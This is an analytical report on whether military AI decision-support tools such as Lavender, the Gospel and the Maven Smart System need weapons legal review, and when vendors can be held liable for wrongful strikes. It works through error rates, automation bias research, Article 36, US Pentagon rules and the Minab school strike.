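# Legal review and vendor liability for military AI decision support

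## Decision-support AI and the two legal questions it raises

A military decision-support system is software that helps people in an armed force decide such things as where to send fuel, which route to take or which building to attack. Armies have used such programs for decades. Many newer ones rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from large numbers of examples. Some of these find, rank or recommend targets, but they do not fire weapons themselves. A person looks at the output and decides whether to act on it.

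Many states have a treaty duty to check new weapons against international law before using them, but lawyers disagree about whether that duty extends to decision-support AI, which only advises. It is also uncertain when the vendor has to pay if its software contributes to a mistaken or unlawful strike.

Both questions concern systems already used in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes Israel's use of two target-recommending systems, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. It also cites reports that US commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System to get in minutes information that once took hours or days. According to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, such systems are fully part of current wars, above all in planning, targeting and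 assessing attacks.

### What the software does, and where

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish three functions of decision support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. A system can describe, for instance by filtering images and flagging important ones. It can predict, for instance where enemy troops will move. It can recommend, by proposing a course of action or nominating a target. One program may do any or all of these, and it need not contain AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always gives the same answer to the same input, and anyone can check the formula. With machine learning, it is often hard to trace why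 an input led to a particular output.

Armed forces plan attacks in a targeting cycle. Doctrines vary, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several into four phases. Commanders first set the goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. In the third phase, mission execution, a unit finds the particular person or object and attacks. Finally, analysts assess the damage. In practice the phases overlap and loop back.

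Blanchard and Bruun consider software that helps set the overall goals still mostly an aspiration, but tools for the other three phases already exist or soon will. During target identification, a system may nominate someone because his pattern of daily movements resembles that of suspected fighters. During execution it may track a chosen target, and afterwards it may estimate what a strike destroyed.

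Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes a target without further human action. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. For that reason, the ICRC does not count a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision.

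Advisory tools are not necessarily safer than autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons have so far mostly attacked missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians (ICRC, 2026), while militaries have used target-recommending software in cities.

Blanchard and Bruun argue that whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon depends as much on its settings and command arrangements as on the machine. Their example is the American Patriot air-defense missile, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. They add that an operator who approves every recommendation effectively turns a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps.

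### An example tool and its errors

This report applies the legal tests to an invented program, called the example tool. It screens 50,000 vehicles a day on the roads of a war zone, of which 500 are military and 49,500 civilian. It detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. An analyst must approve each flag before anyone attacks.

The tool therefore flags 450 military vehicles correctly (90% of 500) and 495 civilian ones wrongly (1% of 49,500). About 52% of its 945 daily flags are wrong. It misses the other 50 military vehicles. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool clears 99% of civilian vehicles, but an analyst who trusted its flags on that basis would be wrong more often than right.

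The 1% is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless vehicles that the tool wrongly flags. The 52% is the share of flags that are wrong, and it depends on how common the real targets are. If *s* is the detection rate, *q* the false alarm rate and *π* the proportion of military vehicles on the road, then

share of flags that are wrong = *q*(1 − *π*) / [*q*(1 − *π*) + *sπ*].

The same tool, used on a road near the front where 5,000 of the 50,000 vehicles are military, produces 4,500 correct flags and 450 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags are wrong.

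People find this hard to keep in mind, an error psychologists call base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the standard example from medicine. Breast-cancer screening may detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, yet if 1% of those screened have cancer, only about 7% of women with a positive result have it. Even physicians often estimate a far higher figure.

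Suppose the army adjusts the tool to require stronger evidence before flagging a vehicle, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 70%. False flags drop to 99, or 22% of all flags, but the tool now misses 150 military vehicles instead of 50. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models the same trade-off for mass surveillance, where a stricter threshold cuts false alarms quickly but, past a certain point, also loses real targets. No setting is technically correct, so someone has to choose one, and who made that choice will matter in a lawsuit.

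That leaves the analyst as the safeguard. An analyst who checks 945 flags in an eight-hour shift has about thirty seconds for each. The known danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It includes acting on a wrong alert and failing to act because no alert came.

Kahn and colleagues tested the first kind on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets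 also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), so what users hear about testing affects how much they defer.

The results are fairly reassuring about trained people, but they transfer poorly to the example tool. The cadets formed their own view before they saw any advice, whereas the tool's analyst sees the flag first. The cadets' task was also short, and no lives were at stake. Still, if the analyst approved 8% of the false flags, that would be about 40 civilian vehicles a day.

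Other research on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and when experts did tasks similar to their real jobs, the effect was weak or absent. This is somewhat reassuring for armies that train their analysts, but less so where volume and speed leave analysts no time to use their training.

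### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must then determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

The duty to review therefore begins long before a weapon reaches the field, and it covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of surveillance software that a state develops for its police, which must be reviewed once the state decides on a military use for it. A modification that changes how a weapon functions requires a new review.

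In its 2006 guide to the article, the ICRC explains that reviewers look at the normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. They must still consider the rules on the conduct of attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians.

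A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions instead of simply passing or failing it. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly otherwise, and suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. For the example tool, an obvious condition would be to use it only on roads where at least one vehicle in ten is military.

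All this assumes that the article applies to such a program, which depends on the disputed scope of "means of warfare", a term the treaty does not define.

The article binds only the roughly 175 parties to the Protocol, which do not include the United States or Israel. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that the United States signed in 1977 but never ratified, and does not list Israel. Both countries still review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy, Buchan notes, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a duty.

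According to the ICRC's guide, the requirement arguably covers every state, since no state may use illegal weapons and a state can hardly obey that rule without checking. Buchan takes a narrower view. He holds that the general duty to respect the law of armed conflict requires a state to check a weapon before fielding it, but not as early as the study stage, when Article 36 already applies.

Each state conducts its own reviews under Article 36, which prescribes no procedure and sets up no outside body to approve or inspect the results. States usually conduct these reviews in secret and classify their conclusions on grounds of national security. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty countries known to conduct reviews, so most parties are probably not complying at all. Secrecy matters more for AI systems because the classified files also contain the error rates outsiders would need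 to judge them.

### Suing the state, or the vendor

An injured person cannot claim money under Article 36 and has to turn to tort law, the part of domestic law that requires those who wrongfully injure others to pay for the damage. The claimant usually has to show that the defendant was careless or supplied a defective product, and that this caused the injury.

The natural defendant is the state that carried out the strike, but under sovereign immunity no one can sue a state without its consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2007), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes how the United States gave its consent by statute. The Act keeps the government immune, however, from claims that arise out of wartime combat (the combatant-activities exception) or in a foreign country. Both exceptions would apply to a claim by a family whose car a US aircraft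 hit abroad. American soldiers struck by their own side face the Feres doctrine, under which courts refuse service members' suits against the government over injuries incident to their service. Courts in other countries are seldom an alternative, since they generally do not hear claims over another state's acts of war.

The vendor has no sovereign immunity of its own, and the Act covers wrongs by government employees, not independent contractors. A claimant who cannot sue the state may therefore sue the company under ordinary tort law. In the United States, the government contractor defense blocks some claims against a supplier that built what the government specified. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* adds that a company may argue that it shares the government's immunity, and that the government has sometimes agreed to cover what a contractor owes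 to third parties, in which case the public pays for a claim against the company.

Decision support also makes causation harder to establish. The vendor of the example tool would argue that its product only raised a flag and that an army analyst approved the strike. The claimant would reply that careless approval is foreseeable when a product sends one person 945 flags a day, more than half of them wrong. Evidence on automation bias supports the claimant, while the West Point results support the vendor.

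### What a review leaves behind

The review file bears on both questions. To assess the example tool, a reviewer needs its detection rate, its false alarm rate and the proportion of military vehicles on the roads where the army plans to use it. The reviewer cannot simply take these figures from the company. Buchan, following the ICRC, stresses that a state buying a weapon must make its own assessment and may not rely on the seller's or another state's view that the weapon is lawful. A proper review therefore produces a dated record of what the state knew about the tool and what it chose to accept.

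In a later claim against the vendor, that account can help either side. If the file shows that the army understood the 1% false alarm rate and chose that setting, the vendor can argue that it delivered what its customer wanted. If the vendor reported a rate of 0.1% while its own tests showed 1%, the army will have approved the tool believing that about a tenth of its flags would be wrong, and the blame shifts to the vendor. If the reviewer restricted the tool to roads near the front and a commander used it on a road full of refugees, the file supports blaming the army, the one party the claimant probably cannot sue. A careful review may therefore protect civilians beforehand but weaken the claims of those who are harmed anyway.

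If officials decided that the software was not a weapon and skipped the legal review, there may be no account of who knew about its errors, and the parties have to reconstruct one from contracts, test reports and emails. If a review did take place, the state has probably classified it, and a claimant may know that it exists but be unable to show it to a judge.

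## Whether Lavender and the Gospel are means of warfare

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel's army used at least three programs to help its officers find possible targets. Lavender identifies people, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people the army has already marked. None of them fires a weapon, so Article 36 covers them only if they form part of a weapon or are a "means" or "method" of warfare.

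### What the three systems reportedly do

Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) reports what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about the early part of the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts. Another system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked men so that the army could bomb them at home, usually at night and with their families present. By Abraham's account, the army developed Lavender itself, which leaves no obvious vendor to sue.

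The officers also said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. They probably meant that about a tenth of the people on the list, up to 3,700, were not militants. The figure cannot be a false alarm rate, because flagging a tenth of all harmless residents in a territory of more than two million would have marked some 200,000 people, far more than were on the list. The 10% figure also depends on whom the army counts as a militant, and the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

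Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how a tool like Lavender probably works from a book and a presentation by officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The program uses positive-unlabeled learning, which means it looks for patterns in the data of people the army already suspects and scores everyone else by resemblance to them. Belonging to the same chat group as a suspect, or changing phones often, might raise a person's score. Officers then choose the score above which someone may become a target. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, the developers cannot simply count how many civilians the program flags by mistake.

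Outsiders know less about the Gospel. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says the system identifies tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. An earlier +972 investigation, as summarized by The Conversation, reported that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military credited the Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

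The Israeli army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel's opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). That is about 430 a day, roughly three times the 2014 rate. The number of these targets that came from software is not public.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the officers' account. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organizes existing intelligence, and says its rules forbid treating anyone as a target merely because they appear in it. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to examine. The analyst must check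 each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

The film *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, revived the dispute in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on testimony from 24 military and intelligence insiders, which the army rejected, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports the army's complaint that some of the insiders lacked the knowledge to testify.

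The film adds witnesses, but it is not independent of the first investigation, and Fortune could not verify the original officers' accounts. The best outside evidence is the Unit 8200 presentation from February 2023, before the war, in which the unit's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a closely related system. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it had any such system, but it does not show how carefully officers checked the results once the war began. The only evidence on that point is the conflicting accounts of the insiders and the army.

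### Weapon, weapon system, means or method

Buchan explains that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Lavender puts names on a list, which is not an act of violence. Some states, including France and Japan, also treat certain cyber operations that disable networks or delete data as attacks, which makes some hacking tools weapons. But Lavender does not damage computers.

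States commonly review whole weapon systems, which include any software integral to them. Buchan's example is Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system, which detects an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land, decides whether to intercept it and guides the interceptor. He counts all of this as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from detection to firing. Between Lavender's output and a strike, analysts vet the names, senior officers approve them, and other units choose the time and the munition. Analysts who approve a name in twenty seconds provide a weaker check, but the other steps remain, so Lavender is probably not part of a weapon system. That would change if an army connected it directly to a weapon's controls. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programs in which decision-support software already cues a weapon platform automatically.

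The remaining category is "means", which lawyers once used more or less as a synonym for weapons. Many now follow Justin McClelland, who in 2003 defined means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns it. In 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposed that a state must review a surveillance system if the system collects and processes information that the state uses in targeting. Buchan applies these definitions and concludes that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? are all means of warfare because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures. In his view, this is true even though people make the final decision. Software for mapping terrain or navigating ships falls outside these definitions.

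The two definitions differ because SIPRI's test drops the word "direct". Artillery crews use maps to aim, so the mapping software that Buchan excludes would often meet SIPRI's test. Human Rights Watch describes a fourth Israeli tool, a program that tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how fully civilians had evacuated each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Officers told journalists that they used the results when deciding what the army could do in a block and with which weapons. The program nominates no targets, so McClelland's definition may not cover it, but SIPRI's clearly does. Its errors could be deadly, because a population count that is too low can make a disproportionate attack look lawful. Human Rights Watch found population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census in military data that seems to come from such a system. SIPRI's wider test is better for catching dangerous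 tools, though it needs some limit to exclude ordinary maps.

The impact of Lavender and the Gospel looks direct enough under either definition. The 2021 book, whose author Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, proposed a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An army that says its software finds targets faster than people could is describing a gain in offensive capability.

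A "method" of warfare is the general way in which a force uses its weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. If the army routinely waited for Where's Daddy? to indicate that a marked man was at home and then bombed the house, as Abraham's sources said, that looks like a method too. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC considers decision-support software a means of warfare when it is integrated into a weapon platform, and holds that software that influences how weapons are used bears on methods. Lavender is apparently not built into any platform, so it would need review on the second ground. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska also considers "method" the surer basis for review.

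A review of Lavender as a means of warfare examines the software and its error rates, while a review of the method must also examine how the military uses the software, including how long officers spend on each name and where the strikes take place.

### The case for a narrower reading

Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far Article 36 applies to decision-support software, and note that states have yet to address the question systematically. One argument for a narrow reach relies on a 2017 paper in which the Netherlands and Switzerland wrote that a state reviewing a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that it acquired and installed as part of that system. On this argument, the duty goes no further, and a free-standing program for sorting intelligence is simply staff work. But if "means" covered only weapons and their parts, it would add nothing to the word "weapon" beside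 it in the treaty. The Dutch and Swiss example also leaves open what else might count as a means.

Others point out that the software is used early in targeting. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call tools such as Lavender only "a very preliminary" part of the process, with further checks to follow. Thorough checks make a tool less dangerous, which is a reason for a reviewer to approve it but hardly a reason to skip the review. The first filter also determines whom the analysts examine.

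Armies keep too many databases to hold a full inquiry into each, but a single official can conduct a review, as Buchan accepts. A one-page note might be enough for a filing system. Complex AI needs a far more thorough review, and Buchan doubts that commanders in the field, even with their legal advisers, would have the technical knowledge to conduct it.

The IDF's description of Lavender is a more serious obstacle. If Lavender merely cross-references what analysts have already gathered, it resembles a card index, and it is a stretch to say that it has a direct impact on offensive capability. If it scores residents and officers set the cut-off, it proposes targets. Its classification therefore depends on a factual dispute that outsiders cannot settle. The Gospel is easier to classify because, even on the IDF's account, it suggests which objects are more likely to have a military connection,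 and an analyst then decides whether they are lawful targets. It therefore processes information for targeting, which satisfies SIPRI's test whichever side is right about the speed of the checks.

### Whether Israel had a duty to review them

Article 36 does not bind Israel, which reviews new weapons as good practice and not as a duty. The reviews help Israel obey the customary rules that do bind it, such as distinction, and keeping them voluntary leaves it free to decide which systems to review and when. Israel endorsed such reviews at a United Nations meeting in 2016, but its statement concerned "new weapons", which gives little assurance that it would review a program the army calls a database. The IDF's account of Lavender and the Gospel describes the checks on each target at length but mentions no legal review of either tool.

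Customary law could fill the gap if Article 36 had become part of it. Custom requires a general practice among states together with *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. When almost every state has joined a treaty, few are left whose behavior could show that the rule exists independently of it. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. Even so, international courts have sometimes accepted very wide and representative membership of a treaty as evidence of custom. The Protocol has such a membership, and Buchan traces a review obligation to the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain exploding bullets.

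Buchan finds two weaknesses in the argument. Far fewer states are known to conduct reviews than have joined the treaty. The conduct of non-members also carries special weight, and neither Israel nor the United States, the only non-members known to review their weapons, accepts a customary duty. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) holds that the duty is arguably customary and binds non-members, but does not set out the evidence. On Buchan's evidence, the customary rule is doubtful.

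Common Article 1, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, provides a firmer basis for a duty to review. Israel is a party to the Conventions, and the article requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. The ICRC derives a duty to review new weapons from the article, and Buchan derives a narrower duty to check them before fielding. Its text does not distinguish weapons from other equipment, so one can argue that a state must check any tool likely to lead its forces into unlawful attacks, whatever the state calls it.

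The duty under common Article 1 starts later than the one under Article 36 and concerns only humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel collected much of the data behind these tools by mass surveillance that violated the right to privacy. A reviewer under Article 36 would have to consider that complaint, but one acting only under common Article 1 could leave it aside. Israel could also reply that it ensures respect for the law by having commanders weigh legal considerations before each strike.

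### Whether a review would have helped

Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, doubt that a missing review is the real problem. They think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle meet the formal criteria of Article 36, because the failures in Gaza lie less in the systems' design than in how the army used them. The software produced so many targets so quickly that it became harder to apply the law properly. Reviewers need not foresee every misuse, so a careful reviewer might have approved both programs.

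In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, Kurz (2026) writes that an analysis of Lavender shows that the system itself violates humanitarian law. Some of the reported problems do come from the design rather than the use. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but Human Rights Watch points out that a program that scores people by their resemblance to suspects can create the opposite presumption. If the Gospel really has a category for civilian buildings whose destruction would shock the public, a reviewer could have rejected that category, because shocking the public does not make a building a military target.

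The line between use and misuse is also less clear than the objection assumes. The 2021 book suggests that rapid approval was part of the plan, because its author wanted to speed up the approval of targets as well as the search for them. A reviewer could therefore have treated hurried checking as the expected use. But a reviewer in 2021 could not easily have predicted the reported decision to let officers adopt whole lists in the first weeks of the war.

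Ben Daniel argues that the law of war examines attacks one at a time and therefore fails when software produces targets by the thousand. That is a fair criticism of checks on individual strikes, because an officer looking at one name cannot see that one name in ten is wrong. But a legal review considers a tool across all its expected uses, so it is one of the few points at which a lawyer can ask whether an error rate is acceptable.

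A legal reviewer would have needed a measured error rate for Lavender. To get one, someone would have had to investigate a random sample of flagged people by other means, because training data like Lavender's contain no confirmed civilians. The reviewer would also have had to ask who counted as a militant in the training data, since a broad definition puts errors into what the program learns.

The threshold needed its own rule, and a reviewer could have set one by fixing a minimum score and requiring a new review before anyone lowered it. With the example tool, moving from the strict setting to the loose one raises the share of wrong flags from 22% to 52%, although the software stays the same. If officers can lower the threshold whenever they run short of targets, approval at one setting gives little assurance about another.

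A reviewer could have required visual confirmation of the target and a new estimate of who else was in the house before a strike based on Where's Daddy?. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place, especially in a war, when people change phones and numbers.

A minimum time for each check is also more practicable than it may seem given the number of targets. If an analyst spent 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds on each of the 430 targets the army struck per day, the checks would fill 18 eight-hour shifts a day. The actual work would take longer because analysts also examine targets that the army doesn't strike, but a large army could find the staff.

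Assaad and Dorsey want reviews to be repeated because machine-learning models can change after deployment. They also want people to be able to question the models' reasoning, and operators to be trained in both the technology and their legal responsibility. Buchan sees no need for continuous review and would require a new one only after a material change. A drift in accuracy could be such a change, but it would prompt a review only if someone were measuring accuracy. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

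None of these conditions works if officers ignore them. The IDF's rules, as it describes them, already require an analyst to check the evidence independently. If both that description and the accounts of Abraham's sources are true, officers did not follow the rule in the first weeks of the war, which supports Assaad and Dorsey. A reviewer cannot prevent that, but can insist that the software record which sources an officer opened and for how long, so that later investigators need not rely on memory.

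## How the United States reviews the Maven Smart System

The public knows more about the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, than about Lavender, because officials have demonstrated it publicly and journalists have obtained its contracts and memos. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so whether anyone must review Maven before use depends mostly on the Pentagon's own rules. Those rules cover weapons, and it is doubtful that Maven is one.

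### From Project Maven to a program of record

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The project's software detected and labeled objects in the footage. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor.

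*Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes a $91.2 million contract that ran from 2020 to 2022, followed by $13 million awarded without competition because, the Pentagon said, rival systems lacked the necessary data connections. In May 2024 the Pentagon agreed to spend up to $480 million over five years, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. For 2027 it has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

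In a memo on March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

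Maven puts data from many sources on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. When a user picks a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. The main one was Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon had a dispute in 2026.

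In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says that is ten times what was possible before.

It is less clear how much of that work the AI did. The Decoder, a technology news site, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps Maven identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Armies usually prepare opening strikes long in advance, so many of those targets were probably on a list before the war began.

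### American rules cover weapons and weapon systems

The Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. Defense Department Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires an authorized lawyer to review "the intended acquisition of weapons or weapons systems", as quoted in the department's account of the process. Directive 2311.01, on obeying the law of war, was reissued in 2020 and extends the review to modifications.

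Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems*, has been in force since September 2019. It applies to the development, procurement and fielding of weapons, including products bought off the shelf or fielded urgently. It also covers cyber tools that amount to weapons, so the Army accepts that software alone can need a review.

These rules do not include the treaty's other two categories, "means" and "methods", so an American reviewer could not treat Lavender as a means of warfare, as Buchan does. The reported practice of bombing marked men at home would not need a weapons review either, unless it involved a new weapon.

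The American test is also narrower than the one in Article 36. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells reviewers to ask whether a weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate or is banned by a specific rule. If the weapon passes, they consider any special limits on its use. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if no use of it could comply with distinction and proportionality. The example tool would pass, since an army could use it lawfully near the front, where about 9% of its flags are wrong. Under Article 36, reviewers must determine whether use would be unlawful in "some or all circumstances", so they would also have to consider its use on the road, where 52% of the flags are wrong.

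Maven is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, since it does not itself injure people or destroy things. It could still be part of a weapon system, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel required for self-sufficiency. In a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, went from detecting a target to acting on it "all from one system". That chain is much shorter than the one from Lavender's list to an Israeli air strike.

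The word "required" counts against including Maven, because the Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles for decades before Maven existed and could still fire them without it. Maven also supports many weapons and is not part of any of them. The better reading is that the rules do not cover it, just as they do not cover radios, maps and other tools of command.

That reading may not last. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official distinguishes a platform for sharing intelligence from one for command and control. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.) The official said that Maven could in theory move from proposing targets for people to review to "doing targeting off of it". If Maven began sending coordinates straight to a launcher,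 a lawyer could argue that it had become a component of that weapon, or at least that the connection had modified the launcher and so required a new review.

The rules do not prevent a voluntary review of Maven, and the Pentagon may have carried one out. It rarely discusses such reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

### Directive 3000.09 leads back to the same definition

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and its current definitions date from 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so anyone relying on these definitions should check the date of their copy.

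The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must approve certain such systems before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the policy does not require a person to approve every attack, although people often think it does, and quotes an Army colonel who believed this.

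Maven more closely resembles a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only targets an operator has selected. The definition includes systems that cue potential targets to operators or rank the targets operators select, and Maven does both. But the definition and the directive cover only weapon systems, and it is doubtful that Maven is one. Even if it were, little would change, because semi-autonomous weapons normally do not need the senior officials' approval.

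CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, would change the directive's definition. They argue that the Pentagon still reads the directive with drones and missiles in mind, although the decision to strike increasingly takes place in the software that directs them. They propose to apply the directive's test to any "agent", including software. Maven would stay outside the definition as long as a person orders each strike. But they also write that the directive should reach any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include Maven. They want the change partly so that the United States can field autonomy faster, so a wider definition would not necessarily mean a stricter policy.

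In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions. The House of Representatives has considered a bill that would require guidelines for software that supports targeting, without calling the software a weapon.

It is hard to check how the Pentagon applies the definition. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

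### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and other counts run from about 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children.

Munitions experts found that photographs of fragments from the strike were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile, as Just Security, an online law journal, explains. President Trump blamed Iran at first, but a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. It traced the mistake to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records still treated the site as military. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes satellite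 images, analyzed by the Washington Post and outside experts, that show the school already had separate entrances by early 2016.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither published findings nor directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Without published Pentagon findings, the following information about AI comes mostly from unnamed officials.

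Some reports blame people for the strike. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the walls and the entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note. The people preparing the strike missed the note because the military's systems did not share the information.

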